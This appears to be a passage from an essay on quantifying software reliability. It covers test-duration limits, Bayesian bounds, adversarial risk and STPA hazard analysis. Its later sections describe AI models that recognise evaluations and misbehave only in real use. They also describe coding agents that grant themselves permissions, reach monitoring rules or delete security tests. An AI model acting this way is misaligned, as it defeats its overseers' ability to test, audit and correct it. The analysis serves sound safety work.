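AECL's fault tree shows the danger of giving software a failure rate and also the danger of leaving it without one. AECL's numbers were worthless, but leaving programming errors out of a calculation that adds up probabilities has the same effect as giving them a probability of zero.

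### How long a test would have to run

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take anyone to measure probabilities as small as AECL's. They accepted that a program encounters the conditions that trigger its failures at random, but argued that the required failure rates are too low to observe.

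A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails about once in ten billion hours. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. If the system failed once in a billion hours instead, the wait with 10,000 copies would still be about 11 years. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

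Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the limit for a ten-hour mission, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to expose the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain rarely cause failures and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

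Testing is much more practical for a system that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing cover as many inputs as ten billion hours of use. Testing at that speed saves no time for a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second, because the tests take as long as the use they cover.

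### Why a clean test gives an even chance of another

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a test without failures should change an engineer's beliefs about a program's failure rate. They assumed that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, and that every rate is equally likely before the test.

A program with rate λ gets through t₀ hours without failing with probability e^(−λt₀). After a clean test, the probability of each rate is therefore proportional to e^(−λt₀). The area under that curve is 1/t₀, so multiplying by t₀ makes the total equal to one:

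p(λ | no failures in t₀ hours) = t₀ e^(−λt₀)

The chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt), averaged over all the possible rates:

P = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × t₀ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A thousand clean hours give an even chance of a thousand more.

The formula gives a lower chance of avoiding failure over longer periods. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years that implies about 100 million flight hours. After a 10,000-hour test without the failure, the chance that the fleet never suffers it is 10⁴ / (10⁸ + 10⁴), or about one in 10,000. The test alone gives almost no reason to expect such a long run without failure, though this doesn't mean the software is bad.

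Littlewood and Strigini admit that their assumption of ignorance is rather unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. They therefore worked out what a team would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing without failure, that the program has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their solutions, the team must already put that chance at 46%, so nearly all of its confidence comes from something other than the test.

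### Programs that fail together

If a team can't show that one program is reliable enough, it could commission three from separate programmers and use the majority answer. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program runs once a second and gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that two are wrong at the same time is about one in 100 million per hour. If they don't, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

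In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They ran each of 27 programs, written separately to one specification, on a million inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on no more than about 170 inputs, but they did so on 1,255.

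Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are hard for every program, much as some hazards are hard for every team to find. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 10% of those and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together once in a million inputs, but the pair actually fails together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or once in 10,000. A flaw in the specification is worse still, because every team builds it into its program.

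Several versions of a program can still be better than one. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton, who analyzed Knight and Leveson's data and found that a vote among three programs was five to nine times as reliable as a single program. But a large improvement is hard to prove in advance. Butler and Finelli note that if two programs fail together once in ten million hours, a team would most likely not see it happen in 100 years of testing.

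### Software that may be perfect

In 2012 Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way to combine two programs without assuming that they fail independently. One is complex and performs most of the system's functions. The other is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, so it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail however long it ran.

Suppose the complex program fails on one demand in 1,000, which testing can show, and there is a one in 100 chance that the simple program is imperfect. Both can fail on a demand only if the complex program fails and the simple one is imperfect, so the chance that both fail is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. This holds even if an imperfect simple program would fail on exactly the same demands as the complex one. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple program is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to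 the next, so an input that makes the complex program fail doesn't make the simple one more likely to be imperfect.

The weak point is the figure of one in 100, because it is a judgement about a single program and the same misunderstanding could affect both. If the engineers misunderstand what a safe shutdown requires, they may verify the simple program perfectly against the wrong requirement. An assessor has to allow separately for the chance of such a shared mistake, which could easily be greater than one in 100,000.

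### Working from the worst case

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor use a judgement of this kind. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

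A program stops an industrial press when a hand enters it, and it has passed 10,000 test demands without failing. From the way the engineers built and checked it, an assessor is 90% sure that it has no flaw. If it does have one, the assessor makes no claim about how often it causes a failure. Let u be the chance that a flawed program would pass the 10,000 tests. The chance that the real program survives another 10,000 demands is then

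(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

If u is close to 0, the tests would almost certainly have exposed a flaw. If u is close to 1, a flaw would be so mild that it probably wouldn't show in the next 10,000 demands either. The worst case is u = 0.49, which corresponds to a program that fails about once in 14,000 demands, and the formula then gives 97.4%.

If an assessor starts out believing with probability p that the program has no flaw, and the past and future periods are equally long, the worst case is 2√p / (1 + √p). For an assessor who starts at 50%, this is 83%. The table compares the assessor who starts at 90% with one who, like Littlewood and Strigini's observer, starts out treating all rates as equally likely.

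| Future demands | Chance of no failure, if all rates are equally likely beforehand | Worst case, if the assessor is 90% sure there is no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 97.4% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 92.7% |
| No limit | 0% | 90% |

The large improvement comes almost entirely from the 90% figure. Salako and Muhammad list kinds of evidence that could support such a figure, including long operation elsewhere, detailed code analysis, and the quality of the development process, but they don't say how to turn this evidence into a percentage.

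Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives one way to calculate such a probability. If a development process has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight earlier programs without a flaw would give 9/10, the 90% in the example. To reach 99%, the company would need 98 such programs. They would also have to be free of all flaws, not just known ones, and similar enough to the new program. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

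The calculation also treats the demands as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped that assumption and found that testing is not worthwhile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence, because even good results will eventually lower that confidence. In some scenarios, a run with no failures gave less confidence than a run with a few, presumably because a long run without failures can also mean that the tests keep repeating one another.

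### The exchange of 2022

Daniels and Tudor argue that the usual mathematics is wrong for most software. It treats each run as a Bernoulli trial, like tossing a coin with the same bias every time. But most programs have memory, and their surroundings change.

One of their examples is a program that adds one to a counter on every run. It works 65,535 times, and on the next run the counter returns to zero and the output is certain to be wrong. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022), Peter Ladkin replies that these runs were never Bernoulli trials, because each depends on the ones before. To use the model, engineers must define a trial and start each one from the same state, usually by clearing the memory. This is a good answer for a simple shutdown device, but it doesn't cover machines like the Therac-25, which did not clear its counter between passes.

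Another example is a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing and then fails the next day. Daniels and Tudor say that such a record would have made engineers highly confident that the software was correct. But by Littlewood and Strigini's result, the program had an even chance of failing within the next four years. At 95% confidence, the zero-event formula rules out only rates above one failure every 16 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call it a textbook mistake to leave out some of the dates on which the program will be used.

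But engineers can sample the dates only if they know the date matters. Ladkin himself describes a trial in the North Sea in which testers jammed GPS signals and a ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar didn't use GPS, but one small component took its timing from GPS. Ladkin accepts that unrecognised inputs of this kind make a reliability estimate misleading, and says developers must know exactly what inputs their system takes. This is the strongest point on Daniels and Tudor's side, because it means the statistical argument also depends on a complete list, in this case of inputs.

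Both sides agree that no feasible test can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini object to dropping statistics where the requirement is less strict. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, partly because a hard-wired system could also shut the reactor down. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that the software met this limit. By the zero-event formula, about 4,600 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence.

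Daniels and Tudor would instead rely on the aviation approach, with more use of formal methods, which check software by mathematical proof. They write that in nearly 30 years, with some 27,000 commercial jets in service, nobody has ascribed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a statistical argument made without numbers. They are right, and the record also excludes accidents caused by software that correctly implemented dangerous requirements. Daniels and Tudor put both 737 MAX crashes in that category and call requirements the weak link.

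Their evidence for formal methods includes a trial on car software in which the organisers had planted 48 errors. Human reviewers and two software tools all found the 48. The formal tool also found a 49th that nobody had planted, and in one case it cut the work from 52 hours to 10. Tudor's company makes that tool, so an independent trial would be more convincing. The planted errors were also ones that somebody had already thought of.

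Ladkin ends with the case of a company whose sensors have gone decades without a software failure. The software predates IEC 61508, so the standard nominally requires the company to write it again. Ladkin thinks keeping the proven program is more sensible than replacing it with an untried one. He is probably right if the software stays in the same use, but the Therac-20 is a reason for caution about moving it to a new one. The Therac-20's typing flaw injured nobody until AECL built a machine without the interlocks.

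Ladkin, Littlewood and Strigini have the better argument on whether design flaws can be given probabilities. A flawed program in a given setting does have a failure rate, and the counterexamples show poor sampling more than a fault in the theory. Daniels and Tudor are more convincing about practice. Ladkin agrees with them that engineers can't simply look up the required hours in the IEC table, and says there are many stories of clients who want to. Jones (2022), commenting in *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal* on the launch of the journal that published Daniels and Tudor's paper, pointed out that there isn't enough data to check such models.

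### What an update does to the evidence

Like test miles, failure-free hours are evidence only for the version that produced them, unless engineers can justify keeping the old data. Daniels and Tudor add that 10,000 hours without a failure is much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten fixes, although no known defects remain in either case. A fix can also add a new flaw, and Littlewood and Strigini set no upper limit on the harm this could do. They cite evidence that some large systems reach a stage where a fix is as likely to reduce the software's reliability as to improve it.

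When conventional software changes, engineers can sometimes keep part of the old evidence. They may be able to show that a change to a car's display can't affect its brakes, because the two programs run on separate computers. Retraining a neural network usually changes a large share of its parameters at once, so there may be no unchanged part to which the old evidence still applies. The new model can be better on average and still fail in a situation that the old one handled.

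Frequent updates can therefore prevent a team from finishing a test. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 300 km a day, and the company retrains their perception model every two weeks. Each version drives 4.2 million km. The imaginary AEB system from earlier must drive about 9 million km without unintended braking to show with 95% confidence that it meets its limit of one such event every 3 million km. A version with no such events reaches only 75% confidence before the next one replaces it.

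One of Daniels and Tudor's objections does not apply to a learned model that classifies each image separately. Such a model keeps no memory from one run to the next, so it has no hidden counter that could overflow. However, successive images of the same pedestrian are still far from independent, so a trial should be a whole encounter rather than a single image.

Hardly anyone would claim that a perception model has no flaws, so conservative Bayesian inference has to start from a weaker belief. An assessor could claim to be 90% sure that the model fails on at most one demand in a million. In the example with 10,000 past and 10,000 future demands, this lowers the worst case only from 97.4% to 96.4%. But the 90% is harder to justify for a neural network than for code, because engineers can't check a network's parameters line by line.

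The old version's record is still some evidence about the retrained model. Suppose the record gives the old version a 99% chance of getting through the next month without a failure, and the team is 90% sure that the retrained model is at least as good. The retrained model's chance is then at least about 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%. A longer record for the old version could raise this lower bound to 90% at most, so the team would learn more by testing the retrained model.

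## Why average-case coverage fails against an adversary who chooses the scenario

If someone sets up the triggering conditions on purpose, the failure rate of a design flaw no longer predicts how often a system fails. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, so its calculations avoid this problem, but the same kind of coverage claim is much weaker for a system that has adversaries.

Suppose a company has tested situations that make up 99.9% of a robotaxi's expected encounters, and the car handles all of them safely. Even if it fails in every untested situation, a pedestrian who meets it by chance faces a risk of at most one in 1,000 per encounter. But someone who knows of one situation in which the car fails and can recreate it may be able to make the car fail every time.

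### An average and a maximum

Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in normal use, and h(x) the probability that the system causes harm in that scenario. When scenarios arise by chance, the risk per encounter is an average over all of them:

R(chance) = Σ P(x) h(x)

An adversary who knows the system and can create any scenario in a set S will pick the worst one, so the risk is a maximum:

R(adversary) = max h(x), over all x in S

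The operational profile P doesn't appear in the second formula. If the company raises its coverage from 99.9% to 99.99%, the upper limit on the average falls tenfold, but the maximum doesn't change unless the company happens to find and fix the worst scenario during the extra testing. A small missing mass doesn't limit the maximum either, because it is also a probability under normal use.

Most real adversaries know less than this. One who knows nothing about the flaw can still try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

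1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For a flaw that one attempt in a million triggers, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

At one attempt per second, a million attempts against an online service take less than 12 days. Against a car on a street, they would take centuries, so the same flaw can be tolerable in the car but not in the online service. An operator who notices the failed attempts and blocks the attacker after the first thousand keeps the risk at 0.1%. But a single success can be enough, because the attacker can then repeat it or tell others about it.

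Partial knowledge also helps an attacker a great deal. Suppose the robotaxi's untested 0.1% of encounters all occur in snow, snowy encounters make up 1% of the total, and the car fails in every untested one. An attacker who knows only that snow matters, and picks snowy encounters at random, succeeds 10% of the time and needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

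Security engineers have long had to plan for the worst case. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham discussed cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify each other. A protocol is harder to get right than it looks because, although it may contain only two to five messages, an opponent who controls the network can change any of them. Anderson and Needham compared the task to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong" at the worst possible moment. They contrasted this with programming Murphy's computer, which Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes as subject to random errors and mistakes.

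One published protocol had a serious flaw that nobody noticed for 12 years. Another, which Needham helped design, had a flaw that went unnoticed for 17. Even heavy use would probably not have exposed either flaw, because honest users have no reason to send the messages that trigger it. An engineer who applied the zero-event formula to a long record of honest use would have calculated a very low failure rate for both protocols.

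### The dispute over terrorism risk

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of a terrorist attack. It used event trees, the method of the 1975 reactor study. Experts supplied probabilities for the steps, including the terrorists' choices.

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the model. The council's committee reported in 2008 that treating terrorists' decisions purely as random variables was a fundamental problem. Random variables suit natural disasters, but terrorists observe the country's defences and look for weaknesses. The committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also pointed out that a first attack would change all the model's assumptions, so the same analysis couldn't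 cover a second one. The committee found mathematical errors as well, and advised against using the model until DHS had corrected its deficiencies.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) imagined using the model to assess the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to terrorists targeting the World Trade Center and using aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

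Suppose an attack involves five choices with ten equally likely options each, which makes 100,000 combinations. One combination would kill 10,000 people, and each of the others would kill ten. The average is about ten deaths, which is correct for attackers who choose at random, but an attacker who knows which combination is worst would choose it and kill 10,000.

The comparison with 2001 benefits from hindsight. An analyst in 2000 who assumed that terrorists would choose the most damaging attack would have predicted the 2001 attack only if the model included it. Replacing an average with a maximum changes how analysts weigh the scenarios they have listed, but doesn't add any they missed.

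Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, added that an attacker who learns an estimate can make it wrong. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. The attacker carries out the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely never happen.

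Past records can mislead defenders even if the attacker never sees their analysis. Brown and Cox invented these figures to show how:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups do roughly twice as well with attack B as with attack A. A looks more dangerous in the totals only because skilled attackers mostly chose it. A defender who has only the totals will strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushes attackers towards B, a larger share of attacks may succeed.

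### The defence of probabilities

DHS didn't accept all of the committee's criticism, and several risk analysts defended the use of probabilities. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, argue that a probability is always a degree of belief, whether it concerns a pump or a terrorist. Analysts can estimate probabilities from what they know about current defences and the terrorists' aims and abilities, and revise them when the defences change.

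They also think numbers are clearer than the words intelligence agencies tend to use. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his co-authors what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Ezell and colleagues concede that analysts can rarely tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so they suggest showing decision-makers both the original and the revised risks. They object to the committee's alternative because it replaces what intelligence agencies know about terrorists with the assumption that terrorists always make the choice that best serves their aims. The objection is reasonable, because real attackers make mistakes and copy each other, and a defender who plans only for a perfect opponent may neglect more likely attackers.

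Co-author Barry Ezell later wrote that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't do this when the terrorists know more than they do. Brown and Cox also cite an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting conflicts, in which simple models that relied heavily on each country's recent past came close to the system's target of 80% accuracy. But a model that relies only on the past misses every new conflict by definition, so it can score well on average and still miss all the events that matter most.

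Ezell and colleagues are right that degrees of belief about an opponent can be coherent and useful. A government with a limited budget has to decide which attacks to take more seriously, with or without numbers, and estimates can help it set priorities. But a 1% estimate describes what the analysts believe and doesn't limit what an attacker can do, so it can't support a claim that the defences cover 99% of the danger.

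### Planning against several possible attackers

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, or choosing the plan whose worst result is least bad. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people at an undefended target, 100,000 at a heavily defended one, and 200,000 at either target if the defender splits the budget. The attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack would work, and always picks the one more likely to succeed.

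They calculate that if the attacker can investigate only B, defending B saves 540,000 lives and splitting the budget saves 576,000. The expected deaths below follow from the same assumptions.

| What the attacker finds out | Defend A | Defend B | Split the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
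| Worst case | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A conventional analysis would predict attack B and defend against it, which is the best plan if the attacker learns nothing. Splitting the budget is better in the other two rows and has the best worst case, but it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending only against B if the attacker learns nothing.

Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both options, because the attacker may then give up. The attacker gives up 28% of the time, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds. The overall chance of a successful attack is therefore 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who learns nothing. More people die on average under the split budget, even though fewer attacks take place.

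The National Research Council proposed models in which both sides make decisions. In one, the defender makes an investment that the attacker can see, the attacker responds, and the defender then uses what it invested in. Game theory usually assumes that each side knows facts about the other, such as its aims. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid that drops this assumption. The analyst must still estimate the opponent's aims and beliefs, which is part of the problem that Ezell and colleagues were trying to solve.

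All these models are limited to attacks that somebody has listed. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) reports on a wargame in which the defenders used a version of STPA designed for deliberate attacks. The attackers, who had incomplete knowledge of the system, proposed 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and ten of the 21 at least partly succeeded. This 48% success rate comes from a single exercise and is an average over all the proposed attacks, but a real attacker who knew which ten worked would use only those.

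### Guarantees over a whole set, and random inspection

A defender can also try to limit the worst case directly. The delivery robot with a weak motor can't hit anyone hard on level ground, whatever anyone does to its software. A mathematical proof can give a similar guarantee for every input in a defined set. For an image classifier, it might show that changing the brightness of any pixels by less than 1% won't alter the label. An opponent can't find an exception within that set, but the proof doesn't apply if they put a different object in front of the camera.

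Anderson and Needham report that formal methods had found many flaws in protocols but couldn't handle every protocol engineers wanted to check. In their experience, most of the work was writing the protocol down precisely, and after that any bug was usually obvious. They suspected that the clear thinking this required helped as much as the mathematics.

Random inspection works differently, because the attacker can't predict the defender's choices. Suppose a site has ten gates and enough guards for two. If the guards always stand at the same two gates, an informed attacker gets in every time. If the defender picks two gates at random each night, the attacker has an 80% chance of getting in, whichever gate they choose. Repeated attempts then favour the defender, since an attacker who tries on ten nights has an 89% chance of meeting a guard at least once. The random draw doesn't help if the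 attacker can see where the guards are before choosing a gate.

### When the system can recognise the test

Testers check a small sample of a system's behavior and hope that it represents the rest. Ordinary software can't undermine the sample by behaving differently when it is tested. A car that doesn't classify fast skateboarders as pedestrians will make that mistake as readily on a test track as on a street.

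An AI system could be this kind of adversary if it had a reason to fail selectively and some ability to tell tests from real use. The reason would be a goal or habit, produced by its training or instructions, that favours good behaviour in tests and something else afterwards. Neither condition requires much intelligence. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. The motive was the company's, and the software only recognised the tests, but the cars would still have produced clean results however many times the official test was repeated.

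Researchers call a language model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". They can measure it by showing the model transcripts of both and scoring how often it labels them correctly. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. A high score is evidence that the model has this ability, but not that it has any reason to act on it. Many test questions look artificial, and a model may recognise them and still answer exactly as it would in real use. A low score isn't fully reassuring, because the model may not report everything that affects its behaviour.

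An overall accuracy score can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it has strong evidence that a situation is real. It finds such evidence in 5% of real cases and, by mistake, in one test in 10,000. If it labels everything else a test, its accuracy on an even mix of tests and real cases is just over 52%, barely better than guessing. But it has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If it does, the zero-event formula would put its rate of misbehaviour below 0.3% with 95% confidence, although its rate in real use is 5%.

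A much larger campaign of 30,000 tests would have a 95% chance of catching this model at least once. Even then, misbehaviour would appear in the tests at one five-hundredth of its real rate. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who strikes only when the chance of success passes some threshold, and note that defenders who don't know the threshold can't work out the risk. Testers facing this model would have the same difficulty.

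Better evidence comes from giving a model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. If it behaves worse without them, the test results overstate its safety. This doesn't establish intent, because the model may have learned to answer carefully whenever a prompt looks like an exam. The cause doesn't matter for a statistical bound, since the tests are an unrepresentative sample either way, but it matters a lot for the worst case. A model with only this habit encounters dangerous situations as often as they arise in normal use, while a model that pursues a goal might wait for one or help bring it about.

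Testers can use a form of random inspection by sampling cases from real use and reviewing them afterwards, so that nothing marks a case as a test while the model is working on it. This is suitable only where people can tolerate a failure or stop it before it does damage. Developers have to build an imitation power grid to test whether a model would misuse control of a real one. Tests for the most serious failures are therefore often the easiest for a model to recognise.

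## Whether STPA works for AI agents that can change their own controls

A developer who can't rely on tests of an AI agent can still examine who could stop it, what they would need to know first, and how quickly they could act. (An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a command line.) STPA can help with this because it treats software, people and organisations as controllers and can find unsafe scenarios in which no part fails.

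In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue that STPA is a good fit for AI because engineers already use it on systems that contain people, who are also hard to inspect and sometimes deceive. Engineers have applied it to organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of employees who collectively know far more. Barrett and colleagues admit that AI may differ from people in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive. They also cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI system and found causes that less structured methods may miss.

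### From hazard analysis to rules on tool use

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user books a medical appointment at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues, even though no tool has failed and nobody has attacked the system.

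To anticipate such cases, the team lists the people affected and what they value, then turns each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak. The team works out which behaviour could cause the loss and writes a requirement to prevent it. Because a language model might not follow a requirement written in words, Doshi and colleagues turn it into a rule that ordinary software can check: no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Another rule requires the agent to email every attendee directly after it changes an event.

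The rules sort actions into four groups: blocked, required, allowed without asking, and allowed only if the user confirms. Separate software would intercept every tool call and apply the rules, so safety wouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Each tool would also need labels showing what it can do, whether its data is confidential and how far to trust its output.

Doshi and colleagues checked a logical model of this design with the program Alloy, which tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. These results are preliminary and apply to a model, since the software that would intercept real tool calls had not yet been built. They also depend on correct labels, because an appointment wrongly marked "public" could still end up in an email.

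The result holds for the three given tools. If the agent can install a fourth, the number of possible sequences of ten calls, counting only which tool it uses at each step, rises from 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. About 94% of these sequences include the new tool, and the original check covered none of those. A general rule against sending private data outside the company would still apply if the new tool had the right labels. Doshi and colleagues say an open market for tools would need further ways to establish trust in labels. They also limit their proposal to agents with one narrow task, because precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent are hard to write.

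### A coding agent inside an AI company

A coding agent has a much wider task. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled one that works on its developer's software. The developer is a generic company that they reconstructed from public documents. They define "loss of control" as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

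Their STPA diagram has three controllers:

| Controller | Commands |
|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop the agent; replace its output with a trusted model's |
| Software engineer | Stop the agent; give it instructions by chat; change its permissions |
| Coding agent | Write code; run commands on the computer |

Carlucci and colleagues considered four ways in which each of seven commands could be unsafe. They identified 22 unsafe control actions, covering 19 of the 28 combinations. In the unsafe control action they highlight, oversight staff stop the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The staff may have recognised the danger but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. According to the public documents, human review happens about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent that went straight on to another task and acted every ten seconds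 would take about 180 more actions in that time. Even stopping the agent quickly may not be enough if automated systems have already received the output, or if programs that the agent started keep running.

Some of the empty boxes look like omissions. For example, there is no entry for replacing the agent's output too late, although a replacement is useless once someone has acted on the original. Carlucci and colleagues call their results exploratory and expect that other analysts would draw a different diagram. They haven't confirmed that the hazards occur in practice, which would require a company's internal data.

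They also applied System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which looks for gaps in a description of how people intend to run a system. Their description combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with related reports and laws. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents don't specify who maintains the policy on what the model may access, assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, pauses or restricts a model when confidence in it drops, or reports incidents to the regulator. The documents also describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), but not who writes and updates the rules for each. Companies may well have people doing all this without saying so publicly.

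Carlucci and colleagues add that one named role can expand a model's deployment but none can reduce it. That seems overstated, because their table includes an executive safety officer who can "authorise or restrict" the deployment's scope. The clearer gap is that nobody is named to pause a model already in use.

### Adding one link to the diagram

STPA analyses the control structure that the team has drawn. A coding agent edits files, and a company may also keep its permission settings, monitoring rules and tests in files. In a passage that Carlucci and colleagues quote, OpenAI acknowledges that its internal coding agents can read the code of their safeguards and might try to modify them. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a research design called Hyperagents, in which the agent can edit its own program, including the procedure for modifying the agent.

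Suppose an engineer asks the agent to repair a failed software release. The agent lacks access to a folder it needs, so it edits the settings file to give itself access. In the original diagram, only the engineer can change permissions. The agent now has that command too, which raises four new questions.

| How the command is unsafe | The agent changes its own permissions |
|---|---|
| Not given | The engineer relies on the agent to give up access after the task, and it doesn't |
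| Given when it shouldn't be | The agent gives itself access to the rules of the software that monitors it |
| Given at the wrong time | The agent widens its access before the engineer has approved the change |
| Held for the wrong duration | The agent narrows its access for a review and widens it again afterwards |

The original analysis covers part of this. It lists excessive permissions as a hazard, and its unsafe control actions include running commands beyond the scope of the task. Its loss scenarios include an engineer with outdated information and an agent that works around a restriction. But the engineer and the agent never give opposite commands about the same permission in these scenarios. The diagram has one controller for permissions, so the team had no prompt to ask which change lasts if the engineer withdraws access and the agent restores it, or whether the new access could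 extend to the system that delivers the stop command.

An agent can also remove a link. Suppose the engineer asks it to speed up a slow set of tests, and it deletes the slowest one, which checked a security property. Later changes pass without that check. Carlucci and colleagues list the relevant hazard, that the system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, monitoring tools or training data. But they trace only one of their 22 unsafe control actions, writing harmful code, to that hazard. None of the seven commands is "change a test" or "change a monitoring rule", so the four questions don't lead the team to explore it.

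*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) calls control over a self-modifying agent a "snapshot property", meaning that it describes what the agent does now and doesn't guarantee that people will be able to correct the agent after its next change.

### Treating each change as a command

STPA allows a team to respond by drawing the permission settings, monitoring rules and tests as things that someone controls. Adding or removing a link then becomes a command that can be unsafe in its own ways, as in the table above. When Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own hazard-analysis tool, one hazard they found was that the tool's governing rules could change between runs.

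Asking the four questions about adding and removing each link is much less work than analysing every possible diagram. If an agent can switch 20 links on or off, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible diagrams, but only 20 × 2 × 4 = 160 questions. The number of questions is small because the team considers one change at a time, so it could miss a dangerous combination, such as wider access together with a missing log.

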